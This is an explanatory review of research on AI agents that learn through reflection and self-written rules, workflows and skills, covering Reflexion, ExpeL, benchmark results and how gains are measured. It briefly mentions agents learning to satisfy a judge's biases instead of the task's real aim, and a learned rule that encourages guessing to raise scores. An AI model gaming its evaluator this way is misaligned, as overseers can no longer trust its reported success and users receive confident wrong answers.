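# Measured gains from reflection and self-written instructions in AI agents, and what a ban on self-editing would cost

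## What does it mean for an agent to write its own instructions, and how is the gain measured?

A large language model generates text by continuing the text in front of it, called its context. Its output depends on that context and on its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It acts through tools, such as a browser, a search engine or a command line, receives the result and acts again. The prompts, tools and code that turn the model into an agent are called its scaffold, though some researchers say "harness".

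Developers can improve an agent by training its model further, but training is slow and expensive, and many of the strongest models belong to companies that don't release the weights. The context is much easier to change, so since 2023 researchers have built agents that write notes, rules, workflows or skills from their own experience and read them on later attempts, while the weights stay the same.

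*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, which it divides into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Both parts affect what the agent does, so an edit to Σ can change its behaviour without changing θ. A person can also read such an edit and undo it, which is rarely possible with a change to the weights.

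*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. An agent in a text simulation of a household had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up a mug at one desk, walked to another desk that had no lamp, tried twice to switch the lamp on, and failed. It then wrote a short reflection, a text that explains why an attempt failed and what to do differently. It wrote that the lamp was on the first desk, so it should go there, find the lamp and then look for the mug. With that reflection in its context, the same model finished the task in three actions.

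The plans and interim notes that agents write during a task also guide their behavior. Ren and colleagues treat this text separately because it normally disappears when the task ends, whereas a change to the scaffold is meant to last. Reflexion's notes fit neither category neatly, since they are kept after an attempt but used only for further attempts at the same task.

### The learning loop

Most methods follow the same cycle. The agent attempts a task, and the scaffold keeps the trajectory, which is the record of the agent's observations, reasoning and actions. Feedback marks the attempt as a success or a failure. A language model, often the agent's own model with a different prompt, reads the trajectory and the feedback and writes a text. The scaffold stores this text and adds it to the agent's context when a later attempt begins.

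Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, write the cycle as cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ, Hₜ), where cₜ₊₁ is the scaffold after task *t*, cₜ is the scaffold before it, and Hₜ is the experience collected so far. Most of the differences between methods are in *f*.

In Reflexion, *f* does little more than append a reflection after each failure. The scaffold usually keeps only the latest one to three, because the models of 2023 could not take in much text at once. In *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the model maintains a shared list of rules, which it can add to, edit, or vote up and down. Later systems often check what the model writes before storing it. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes the general form, in which a rewritten skill replaces the old one only if it passes some check, such as a trial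 on separate validation tasks.

Retrieval also varies. A short list of rules can go into every prompt in full, as in ExpeL. With a large store, the scaffold typically picks the entries most similar to the new task. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, ReasoningBank, one of three methods used, inserted only the closest entry.

### What the agent writes, and where the text sits

A reflection deals with one failed attempt. A rule, or lesson, is meant to hold for many tasks, so ExpeL prompts the model to keep its rules general and leave out particular attempts. A workflow is a reusable sequence of steps for a recurring sub-task. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) had the model replace specifics such as "dry cat food" with a placeholder for any product name, so that the steps could be used for any product search. A skill is a stored procedure, in code or in written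 instructions with optional scripts, that the agent can load when needed. All of these are self-written guidance because the agent writes them and later reads them as instructions.

Agents can also keep raw records, which are stored trajectories and their outcomes with no lessons yet drawn from them. These records contain no advice but can still influence behaviour. For example, ExpeL retrieves successful trajectories from similar tasks and shows them to the model as worked examples, which the model can imitate closely if the new task resembles the old one. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents accumulate records of single episodes and distil them into facts and reusable skills.

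The text can go in several places. GEPA, another of the methods that Chen and colleagues tested, rewrites a strategy section in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. ExpeL adds its rules to the task description and uses retrieved trajectories in place of hand-picked examples. A skill written as code may be added to the agent's list of tools as a new command. Meta-Harness, the third method in the same experiments, has the widest reach because it can edit the system prompt, the memory and skill files, and the program that controls the agent.

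These distinctions are less sharp for the model than on a diagram. Wang and colleagues note that an agent's "memory" is usually just part of the system prompt or extra text in the main prompt. Ren and colleagues define a skill by how it changes the agent and treat where it is stored as a separate matter. The same sentence could therefore be stored in a memory file or in the system prompt, and a ban that covered only the system prompt would miss it in the file.

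### Six benchmarks

Much of the early evidence comes from the six sets of test tasks in the table below. Shinn and colleagues used the first four, among others, and Wang and colleagues used the last two.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Carries out household tasks in a text simulation, such as finding a spatula or chilling a tomato | The simulated task is complete |
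| HotpotQA | Answers questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles | The answer matches the reference answer |
| WebShop | Searches an online shop for a product that a customer has described, and buys it | The purchase fits the request |
| HumanEval | Writes the body of a short Python function from a description | The code passes the benchmark's tests |
| WebArena | Completes 812 tasks on five websites, among them a shop, a forum and a site for software projects | A check of the outcome confirms that the agent did what the task required |
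| Mind2Web | Predicts the next action at each step of a web task with a fixed number of steps | The agent picks the right page element and the right action |

Mind2Web yields two success rates, one for single steps and one for whole tasks in which every step was right. The two can differ widely. An agent that gets 90% of steps right would complete only about 35% of ten-step tasks if its errors were independent. Newer studies use other tasks. Chen and colleagues, for example, used database queries, calls to software interfaces and simulated science experiments, while Piao and colleagues included spreadsheet edits and bug fixes.

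### Where the feedback comes from

The loop depends heavily on the signal that separates good attempts from bad ones. In the HotpotQA experiments of Shinn and colleagues, this signal came from reference answers. After each try, the environment checked the agent's answer against the reference and returned only whether it was right. The agent retried only the questions it had failed, so further tries could raise the score but not lower it. An agent working for a real user seldom has reference answers to check against.

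ALFWorld reports only whether a task is complete, so the same researchers added a hand-written rule that made the agent stop and reflect if it repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. They also tried having a language model judge whether an attempt had gone wrong.

For programming, the agent wrote its own tests, up to six per problem, and revised its code when they failed. The results depended heavily on the quality of these tests. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the solutions that passed the agent's tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised the success rate of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, 16.3% of the solutions that passed were wrong. The agent therefore submitted more faulty code, and its score of 77.1% fell below the 80.1% that GPT-4 reached without Reflexion.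 Some correct solutions also failed the tests, making up 40% of failures on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues consider this kind of error less harmful, since the agent may notice that the test is wrong and keep its code.

They also ran the agent without tests on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into the programming language Rust. The agent still reflected and revised, but it had no evidence about whether its code worked. It solved 52% of the problems, against 60% for GPT-4 alone. A difference of four problems is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that reflection needs outside feedback.

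When there is no answer key or test, a language model can judge whether an agent's attempt succeeded. In Agent Workflow Memory, the agent turns trajectories that the judge marks as successful into workflows for later use, so a lenient judge will let faulty procedures into memory. Ren and colleagues also warn that an agent may come to satisfy the judge's biases instead of the task's real aim. They recommend that researchers report final results with a different judge from the one used for learning, and check that second judge against cases with a verifiable outcome.

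Judges may also read the guidance itself. Piao and colleagues asked a model to score finished skills from their text alone, and its ranking agreed with the test results in 108 of 126 pairs. But the model was poor at predicting whether a single edit would help.

### A second try and a new task

An agent can show improvement when it retries a task it has just failed or when it meets a task for the first time. Reflexion addresses retries. Zhao and colleagues designed ExpeL for unseen tasks, and compare it to a student who works through practice problems several times but sits the exam once. During practice, their agent gathers experience through Reflexion-style retries. In the evaluation, it gets a single attempt and can draw on its rules and past successes.

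An agent that retries a task may succeed the second time without having learned anything, because a model's output usually involves some randomness. A fair test of reflection therefore gives the baseline agent the same number of tries without the notes, as Shinn and colleagues did on ALFWorld. On unseen tasks, the main danger is overfitting, where the guidance reflects quirks of the practice tasks that do not apply elsewhere.

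Piao and colleagues define the training gain as the success rate on the practice tasks with the skill minus the success rate without it. The test gain is the same difference on tasks held back until the skill is final, and retention is the test gain minus the training gain. Because each gain has its own no-skill baseline, retention also allows for differences in difficulty between the practice and test tasks.

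They applied it to 36 skills, one for each combination of six methods and six benchmarks, all with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. On the practice tasks, 21 of the skills improved results. Only five of those kept the whole gain on new tasks, 13 kept part of it, and three kept none. Retention ranged from +3.4 to −15.0 percentage points.

For example, one skill instructed the agent to create a summary file when the task required one. After a round of practice, the method rewrote the instruction to require a summary file for every task. The success rate rose by 5 points on the practice tasks and fell by 5 points on new ones. The new tasks were still of the same type, such as work on different spreadsheets; the study did not test whether a spreadsheet skill helps with other kinds of work.

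### Stating the size of a gain

Researchers can report the same gain as three different numbers. On WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory succeeded on 35.5% of tasks, compared with 23.5% for an earlier agent. The absolute gain is 12 percentage points. The relative gain is 12 / 23.5, or 51%. The earlier agent failed on 76.5% of tasks, so the reduction in failures is 12 / 76.5, or about 16%.

The gap between these figures depends on the starting point. The next table compares the WebArena result with two from Reflexion, including one on LeetcodeHard, a set of 40 difficult programming problems. All three used versions of GPT-4.

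| Result | Before | After | Percentage points | Relative gain | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory, WebArena | 23.5% | 35.5% | 12.0 | 51% | 16% |
| Reflexion, HumanEval | 80.1% | 91.0% | 10.9 | 14% | 55% |
| Reflexion, LeetcodeHard | 7.5% | 15.0% | 7.5 | 100% | 8% |

LeetcodeHard had the largest relative gain of the three, since its score doubled, but the smallest gain in percentage points, and more than nine in ten of the original failures remained. On HumanEval, where there were few failures to begin with, a modest relative gain removed over half of them. Relative gains make methods that start from a weak baseline look better, so a percentage gain is hard to interpret without the starting rate.

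The choice of baseline can affect the reported gain as much as the arithmetic does. The agent that scored 23.5% on WebArena read both the code of each web page and its accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements. Wang and colleagues gave their own agent only the outline. When they restricted the earlier agent in the same way, it scored 15.0%. The gain over that baseline is 20.5 points, or 137%.

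The number of tasks also limits precision. The doubling on LeetcodeHard means that six of 40 problems were solved instead of three. If the 40 problems behave like independent draws, a score of 15% has a standard error of about 5.6 points, compared with a gain of 7.5 points. For a score of 35.5% on WebArena's 812 tasks, the same formula gives about 1.7 points. Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty from the model's own randomness, so Chen and colleagues averaged eight attempts per test task. Ren and colleagues also ask for a full account of the resources used, including computation, tool calls, time and human help, because an agent that reflects and retries uses resources that a single attempt does not.

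## How much does an agent gain from reflecting on a failure and trying again?

Reflexion is one of the simplest ways for an agent to learn from experience without training, and many later methods, ExpeL among them, build on it or use it as a baseline. The method divides the work between an actor, which attempts the task, an evaluator, which scores the attempt, and a reflection writer, which explains the failure. One language model can fill all three roles under different prompts, though the evaluator is sometimes an ordinary program. A run proceeds as follows:

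1. The actor attempts the task with any earlier reflections in its context.
2. The evaluator scores the trajectory, often with nothing more than a pass or a fail.
3. After a fail, the reflection writer reads the trajectory, the score and the earlier reflections, and writes a new one.
4. The scaffold adds the new reflection to memory and drops the oldest if there are already one to three, depending on the task.
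5. The environment resets and the actor starts again, until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the tries run out.

In the example of the mug and the desk lamp, the evaluator reported only that the agent had failed. The reflection writer had to search a long record of opened drawers and visited desks to find that the first desk had a lamp on it. It also concluded, more generally, that the agent should have found the lamp before the mug. On the second attempt the agent still took the mug first, but it succeeded because it now knew where the lamp was, knowledge that would be useless in a different room.

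### The results of 2023

The table gives the main results from Shinn and colleagues. On ALFWorld, the baseline agent also restarted after failures but wrote no reflections. The programming baselines are single attempts.

| Task | Model | Baseline | Reflexion | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks | GPT-3 | about 75% | 97% | +22 |
| HotpotQA with Wikipedia search, 100 questions | GPT-4 | 39% | 51% | +12 |
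| HumanEval, Python | GPT-4 | 80.1% | 91.0% | +10.9 |
| HumanEval, 50 hard problems in Rust | GPT-4 | 60% | 68% | +8 |
| LeetcodeHard, 40 problems | GPT-4 | 7.5% | 15.0% | +7.5 |
| MBPP, Rust | GPT-4 | 70.9% | 75.4% | +4.5 |
| HumanEval, Python | StarChat-beta | 26% | 26% | 0 |
| MBPP, Python | GPT-4 | 80.1% | 77.1% | −3.0 |

The ALFWorld result is the best supported of these, because the baseline had the same chance to start over. The agent with reflections finished 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, while the agent without them stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round. The agent without reflections often took many actions as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. Reflections removed almost all of these errors.

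On HotpotQA the agent used ReAct, a prompting format in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Two older OpenAI models also improved, GPT-3.5 from 26% to 38% and text-davinci-003 from 30% to 55%. All of these gains depended on checking the agent's answers against reference answers to trigger each retry. Shinn and colleagues also tested retries without reflection on HotpotQA, with some randomness in the model's output, and reported that these solved none of the questions the agent had failed at first.

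In another HotpotQA experiment, researchers gave the agent the relevant Wikipedia text and, after a failure, showed it the trajectory of its last attempt. Adding a written reflection to the trajectory raised accuracy by another 8 points. The experiment used 100 questions, so the evidence is modest, but it suggests that the written explanation helped beyond what the record alone provided.

Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 100 WebShop shopping requests and stopped after four rounds because the agent showed no sign of improvement and its reflections were unhelpful. They attributed this to the shop's search engine, which requires varied and precise queries, and concluded that Reflexion cannot solve tasks that need much exploration. StarChat-beta, a small open model, also gained nothing from Reflexion on HumanEval over eight runs. They took this as a sign that only larger models can correct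 themselves this way.

### What the tests and the reflections contribute

The loss on MBPP in Python came at least partly from false passes, where the agent's own tests accept faulty code and the loop ends before any reflection. False passes can't fully explain the loss, because they were about as common on the Rust version of MBPP, at 16%, and Reflexion still gained 4.5 points there. GPT-4 started from a lower score in Rust, so it had more failures to repair. Rust also had fewer false alarms, where correct code fails the agent's tests and is sent back for a revision that may break it. In Rust, 51% of the solutions that failed the agent's tests were correct, compared with 59% in Python.

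The experiment on 50 hard Rust problems measured the effects of tests and reflections separately. GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems with neither, 52% with reflections but no tests, and 68% with both. When it saw which tests had failed and revised its code without writing a reflection, it still solved 60%. Shinn and colleagues concluded that trial and error without a written explanation is ineffective on harder programming tasks.

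The experiment's results rest on differences of only four problems. It also lacked an important comparison, a version in which the model discarded each failed program and wrote a new one from scratch until the tests passed. In the version without reflections, the model still saw its failed program and tried to repair it.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the gains last when the model has no reference answer. They used reasoning tasks on which earlier researchers had reported improvements, and had the model answer, review its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version they used the correct answer to decide when to stop, and in the other the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

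The models answered questions from HotpotQA (here without a search tool), GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and CommonSenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge).

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, correct answer decides when to stop | Revised twice, no outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
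| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every gain in the middle column becomes a loss in the last. When the correct answer is used to decide whether the model tries again, the model never revises an answer that was already right. On a multiple-choice test, learning that one option is wrong would help even someone who was guessing. Without access to the correct answer, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it did change an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably judge their own reasoning.

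Huang and colleagues also found that a poor first prompt can make revision look useful. They repeated an earlier experiment in which the model had to write a text containing 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't clearly say that it must use all of them. With GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the first prompt stated the requirement clearly, the model used 81.8% of the words without any revision, and revising those texts lowered the share to 75.1%.

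This criticism applies more to Reflexion's HotpotQA results than to the others. The baseline agent in ALFWorld restarted under the same rule, and the programming agent had to rely on tests it wrote itself. Huang and colleagues recommend using outside feedback wherever available, and name unit tests as a good source.

### Later evidence on self-correction

More recent work has made it clearer when an unaided second look pays off. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models and expressed the change in accuracy as

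Δ = (1 − A) × R − A × H,

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, R is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H is the share of right answers that it spoils. A model that starts with 95% accuracy and repairs 40% of its errors gains 2 points, and loses them again if it spoils just 2.1% of its right answers. At a starting accuracy of 50%, it could spoil up to 40% before the gain disappeared.

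Two of Zhang's cases show how much the gain depends on the accuracy of the first answers. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short texts, each corrected 35% of its wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the larger model only 5.4%. The smaller model still gained 25.5 points because only 17% of its first answers were right, while the larger one started at 89% and lost 1.1 points. A score of 17% on GSM8K is low enough to suggest a faulty first prompt or answers that were cut short, so part of that gain may be the kind Huang and colleagues warned about.

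Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ and 10 of 28 on GSM8K. On Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations, it lowered accuracy for 9 of 26. Prompts and settings differed across models, so these counts are better evidence that results vary than of how often revision fails.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct reply to Huang and colleagues. It argues that revision works when the model can check its answer against explicit conditions. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, a problem that is hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. Revision raised accuracy on these puzzles from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. No model changed its answer from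 right to wrong on more than 2.1% of the puzzles, but on broader reasoning and knowledge tests that figure reached 13.25%.

On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the gains were smaller, and for most models too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, for example, rose from 34.2% to 35.4%. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models gain less because they start with better answers or already correct themselves while reasoning. They did not test whether using the same amount of computation to generate fresh answers would have raised scores as much.

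Other recent results are less favourable. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared models with people on three tasks. Taking a second look improved people's results on all three, by 4.7% to 17.8% on average, but no model improved consistently. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model tested, gained 0.6% on one task and lost 3.0% on another. In a small pilot for *ReFlect* (2026), models had to stop during a task and check their progress. A Qwen model changed course in one of 60 runs, from one wrong answer to another, and Llama-3.3-70B never did. Much of what the models wrote in these checks was boilerplate reassurance that all was well.

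In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that agents that use tools have a related weakness. A model that has accepted a wrong but normal-looking tool result seldom rechecks it afterwards. They address this by training the model on examples of recovery from such errors. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) cites gains of 15.6 points on competition maths and 9.1 on HumanEval for SCoRe, an earlier method that trains models to correct their own mistakes. Training may well answer the original criticism, but it improves the model by changing its weights, so these gains are little evidence about instructions that an agent writes for itself.

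Better outside feedback can help a great deal without any training. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) tested models on ten tasks with rules they could not know in advance, such as which brands were certified, and varied the error message that followed a mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 37 to 40 percentage points more often with structured suggestions than with a plain-English explanation. GPT-4o-mini gained 13 points, but with 30 attempts per condition that difference could be due to chance. Here the software that produced the error did much of the diagnosis that Reflexion leaves to the agent.

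### Reflection compared with simply trying again

A retry requires another full attempt, and Reflexion adds at least one more model call to write the reflection. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) ran Reflexion on HumanEval with the April 2024 version of GPT-4 and got 87.8% for $3.90. Calling the same model up to five times, until its code passed the example tests in the problem, gave 92.0% for $2.51. Even a single call scored 89.6%. The comparison somewhat favours plain retries, because the example tests are reliable, while Reflexion depends on tests that the model writes. But it shows that HumanEval scores alone are not evidence that reflection helps.

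The same pattern appears when the model gets no outside feedback. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) gave small Qwen2.5 models maths problems and compared several methods with a majority vote over repeated answers, matching the number of tokens (pieces of text) that each method generated. None reliably beat the vote. The smallest model judged all its own answers correct, so the published version of Reflexion never retried on it. Mirzaei therefore also ran a version that always reflected and retried. On the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, this version and a similar method, Self-Refine, scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below the vote. Models of this size are far weaker than those in most current agents.

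*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) offers an explanation from experiments with small code models. A model shown its own failed program tends to write nearly the same program again. Reflections reduced this repetition by roughly a third and worked better than showing the model only its program and the errors. Fresh attempts avoided the problem. They beat reflection by 6.1 points for the smallest model and tied with it at 7 billion parameters, where reflection used 2.5 times as much output. The same repetition may also explain why tests without reflections brought no improvement in the 2023 Rust experiment, where the model was always repairing old code.

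*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful comparison of reflection and plain retrying for agents that act over many steps. A Reflexion agent and a plain-retry agent shared the same first attempt at each task. If it failed, each had up to five more tries, and only the Reflexion agent carried notes from one try to the next. The tests used three lightweight models from 2026, on tasks from WebShop and from MiniWoB, a set of short computer-control exercises.

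Reflexion beat plain retries in four of the six combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.6 to 16 points, and lost in the other two, by 1.3 and 4 points. The largest gain was with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, where success rose from 39% to 55% (95% confidence interval of 8 to 25 points for the gain). So Reflexion can work on WebShop, where it failed in 2023. Both losses were with Z.AI's GLM-4.7-FlashX, which suggests that the model matters at least as much as the task.

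Bai and colleagues also retested reflection on ALFWorld and HotpotQA, using GPT-4o-mini. After six tries on ALFWorld, the agent had solved 76.1% of tasks with reflections and 74.6% without them. After five tries on HotpotQA, it had reached 49% with reflections and 50% without. Plain retries on HotpotQA recovered 14 questions that the agent had failed at first, whereas Shinn and colleagues found none. The model, the number of tries and other details differ from the original experiments, so this is not a strict replication. Still, reflection's gain over plain retries on ALFWorld was 1.5 points, compared with 22 in the original. Later work often reports only the combined gain from retrying and reflecting. For example, *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 66.1% to 80.7% on ALFWorld over three Reflexion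 attempts, without a comparison to plain retries.

In *VRL-Bench*, the Reflexion agent and the plain-retry agent had nearly equal ALFWorld totals, but the Reflexion agent solved 15 tasks that the other missed and missed 13 that the other solved. A reflection helps when its diagnosis is right, but a wrong diagnosis can keep the agent on a bad plan. On one WebShop request, for example, the Reflexion agent failed all six times, while the plain-retry agent tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt. Hiding the reflections on a random quarter of the later tries raised the ALFWorld score to 81.3%.

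Bai and colleagues then built a method that has the model list several possible plans after a failure and divide its remaining tries among them. It scored 1.6 to 17 points higher than plain retries across all six combinations, though the differences for GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance. So far, only its designers have tested it. If other tests confirm the result, much of Reflexion's inconsistency would come from spending every remaining try on a single explanation of the failure.

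## How much do written lessons help on tasks the agent has not seen?

ExpeL was an early attempt to write lessons for new tasks rather than for another try at the same one. Zhao and colleagues tested its parts separately, so their results show what written rules add beyond stored trajectories. They ran the experiments in July and August 2023, using GPT-3.5 to act and GPT-4 to write the rules.

### How ExpeL writes its rules

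The agent first works through a set of practice tasks. It uses Reflexion to retry each failed task up to three times, and the scaffold stores every trajectory. The retries produce more successes and often provide both a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, which a model can then compare.

GPT-4 next reads the stored trajectories in small batches. Some batches pair a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, and GPT-4 looks for what went wrong in the failure. Others contain up to eight successes from different tasks, and it looks for good habits they have in common. With each batch GPT-4 also sees the current list of rules, to which it can make at most four changes. Every rule has an importance count, which works as follows:

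| Operation | When GPT-4 should use it | Importance count |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | The lesson is new and relevant to other tasks | Starts at 2 |
| EDIT | A rule is too narrow or could be better | Rises by 1 |
| UPVOTE | A rule is strongly relevant | Rises by 1 |
| DOWNVOTE | A rule contradicts or repeats another | Falls by 1 |

The scaffold deletes a rule when its count reaches zero, so two downvotes remove a new rule that gains no support. Zhao and colleagues added the counts because even a successful attempt can contain poor moves, and a rule based on a poor move may mislead the agent.

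The resulting lists are short, with 13 rules for HotpotQA, 20 for ALFWorld and 15 for WebShop in the published examples. One ALFWorld rule is to consider how people normally use an object when searching for it. For example, a pan is more likely to be on a stove burner than in a drawer.

At test time, the agent has one attempt at each task. Its context includes the whole list and the most similar stored successes, up to six for HotpotQA and two for the other benchmarks.

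The rule list and the store of trajectories are both complete before the first test task. During the test, the agent can read them but not change them, an arrangement called a frozen memory. ExpeL's measured gains therefore do not require an agent to edit its instructions while it works, and a person could read every rule before the agent used any of them. To keep practice and test tasks separate, the researchers used half of each benchmark for practice and the other half for the test, then swapped the halves.

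### Rules compared with stored trajectories

The baseline was a ReAct agent with the same acting model and hand-picked examples. The table compares it with the full method and with versions that had only the rules or only the retrieved trajectories. The WebShop figures are average scores between 0 and 1, with partial credit for purchases that meet some of the customer's requirements.

| Agent | HotpotQA, 100 questions | ALFWorld, 134 tasks | WebShop, 100 requests |
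|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28% | 40% | 0.665 |
| Rules only | 36% | 50% | 0.675 |
| Similar trajectories only | 31% | 55% | 0.670 |
| Both | 39% | 59% | 0.701 |

The full method gained 11 points on HotpotQA, removing about 15% of the failures, and 19 points on ALFWorld, removing about 32%. Its gain on WebShop was small. There, the agent made a purchase that met every requirement for 37% of requests with rules alone and 38% with trajectories alone.

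ExpeL also did about as well in one attempt as Reflexion did in several. In the same experiments, Reflexion reached 40% on HotpotQA and 54% on ALFWorld after three retries. Both agents' ALFWorld scores are far below the 97% that Shinn and colleagues reported for Reflexion, but their agent used a different model and had 12 rounds of attempts, while Zhao and colleagues stopped each attempt after 20 steps.

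The two middle rows of the table are the most relevant to a ban on self-written guidance, because an agent under such a ban might still be allowed to keep raw records. Losing the rules would lower performance more on HotpotQA, where they brought most of the gain, than on ALFWorld, where trajectories alone did better than rules alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that general advice on searching helps with many kinds of questions, whereas household tasks depend on particular sequences of actions, which the record of a past success contains.

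The results for different kinds of household task fit this explanation only in part. On tasks that involved heating an object, the agent succeeded 13% of the time without memory, 12% with rules and 43% with trajectories. On cleaning tasks, rules raised success from 61% to 87%, and adding trajectories lowered it to 74%. However, the 134 tasks were divided among six types, so each of these figures is based on few cases.

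Some of the HotpotQA gain may reflect how the benchmark is scored. One rule was that if several searches had failed, the answer might be in something the agent had already read. In one question, the agent had to name the team that a basketball player nicknamed "Scat" led to victory in 1939. The baseline agent answered that no information was available. The agent with the rules went back to its first search result, about a player for the Oklahoma Sooners, assumed that he was the right man and answered correctly. HotpotQA scores a wrong answer the same as an admission of ignorance, so a rule that encourages guessing can only help the score, though a user with a real question might prefer the admission.

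The extra text also increases token use. On HotpotQA, ExpeL used about 4,310 tokens per attempt, compared with 1,320 for the baseline. On ALFWorld the increase was smaller, from about 2,050 to 2,860.

### Who writes the rules, and from what

Zhao and colleagues changed the way ExpeL produced its rules and ran it again on HotpotQA.

| Source of the rules | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No rules or retrieved trajectories | 28% |
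| GPT-4, from trajectories and the agent's reflections | 29% |
| GPT-3.5, from trajectories | 32% |
| The researchers, by hand | 32% |
| GPT-4, from trajectories | 39% |

Adding the agent's reflections to the material removed almost all of the gain. The researchers suspect that some reflections contained invented claims that misled GPT-4. A wrong diagnosis in a shared list of rules can affect every task that follows, whereas one made while retrying a single task harms only that task.

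The researchers wrote their own ten rules after studying the agent's mistakes. Several of these cover basic procedure, such as making one search at a time and not inventing new actions, while most of GPT-4's rules cover how to search. The seven-point difference amounts to seven questions, and the comparison used only one set of hand-written rules, so this is weak evidence that models write better rules than people.

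ExpeL's gain over the baseline on HotpotQA fell from 11 points to four when GPT-3.5, the acting model, wrote the rules instead of GPT-4. Much of the gain therefore depended on a stronger model writing rules for a weaker one, rather than on an agent teaching itself. But GPT-4's general knowledge was not enough. When the rules came only from the hand-made examples, with no practice, the agent did no better than the baseline. Practice improved its results, and the improvement was larger when practice included retries.

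The value of stored trajectories also depends on which ones the agent sees. On ALFWorld, ExpeL scored 59% with successful trajectories from similar tasks but 42.5% with successful trajectories chosen at random. The random-choice score is below the 50% it reached with its rules and the original hand-picked examples.

### From one kind of task to another

All these test tasks came from the same benchmark as the practice tasks. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether rules could carry over to another benchmark. They applied the rules written for HotpotQA to FEVER, in which the agent decides whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The agent uses the same search tool in both benchmarks.

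GPT-4 condensed the HotpotQA rules into a paragraph of advice for FEVER, using a few solved FEVER examples as a guide. The advice raised the agent's success rate on FEVER from 63% to 70%. When GPT-4 wrote the advice without the examples, the rate rose to only 65%. The agent had no FEVER trajectories to retrieve, so the advice was the only addition to its prompt.

The experiment does not show how much of the seven-point gain came from experience with HotpotQA. GPT-4 might have written useful advice from the FEVER examples alone, but the researchers did not test this. The two benchmarks are also closely related, and much of the transferred advice, such as rephrasing a query that finds nothing, concerns the search tool they share.

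### Notes that change after every task

ExpeL needs a separate practice period, but several methods from 2025 can work without one. In these methods, the agent updates its notes after each task and uses the new version on the next, which researchers call online learning. A fair score counts only the answer the agent gives before it learns from that task, so each lesson can help only with later tasks.

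*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) uses a single document of strategies and code snippets. In the version that later researchers tested most closely, the model reads the document, attempts a task, and then rewrites the document to take account of the latest input and output. This method needs no reference answers because the model itself selects what to keep.

Rewriting all of an agent's notes at each step can destroy what it has learned. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran this method on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to carry out tasks in simulated apps such as email and file storage. After 60 tasks, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent with no notes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues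 call this context collapse. This is a single case from the designers of a competing method, but any method that lets a model replace its whole memory runs the same risk.

Across all of AppWorld, Dynamic Cheatsheet still raised the average score of the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, from 42.4% to 51.9%. That average combines two test sets, one harder than the other, and two measures of success. Task completion is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every check, and scenario completion is the share of scenarios in which it completes every variant of a task, typically three.

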